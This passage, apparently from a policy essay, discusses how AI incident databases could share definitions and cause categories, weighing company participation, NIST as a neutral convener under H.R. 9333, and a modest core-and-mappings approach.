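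Sceptics can answer that a vocabulary based on news reports would mainly suit news reports. Companies hold the technical details needed to classify causes, so the categories for causes will probably remain crude unless companies take part. But they may press for definitions that limit their liability. A neutral organiser could reduce that risk. NIST is a plausible candidate because it sets standards but doesn't regulate AI companies, and H.R. 9333 would give it the job of bringing the groups together.

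A modest version therefore looks feasible now. The public databases could maintain a small core and the mappings between their own taxonomies, and treat each legal definition as an outside term with a date. A body that also covers companies' internal records would probably need legal protection for those who report, or a host as trusted as NASA is in aviation. H.R. 9333 would help start such a body but not keep its work consistent. Its replacement text provides for common definitions and future updates to the database, but does not require that terms keep their meaning or that old records be reviewed when a definition changes.
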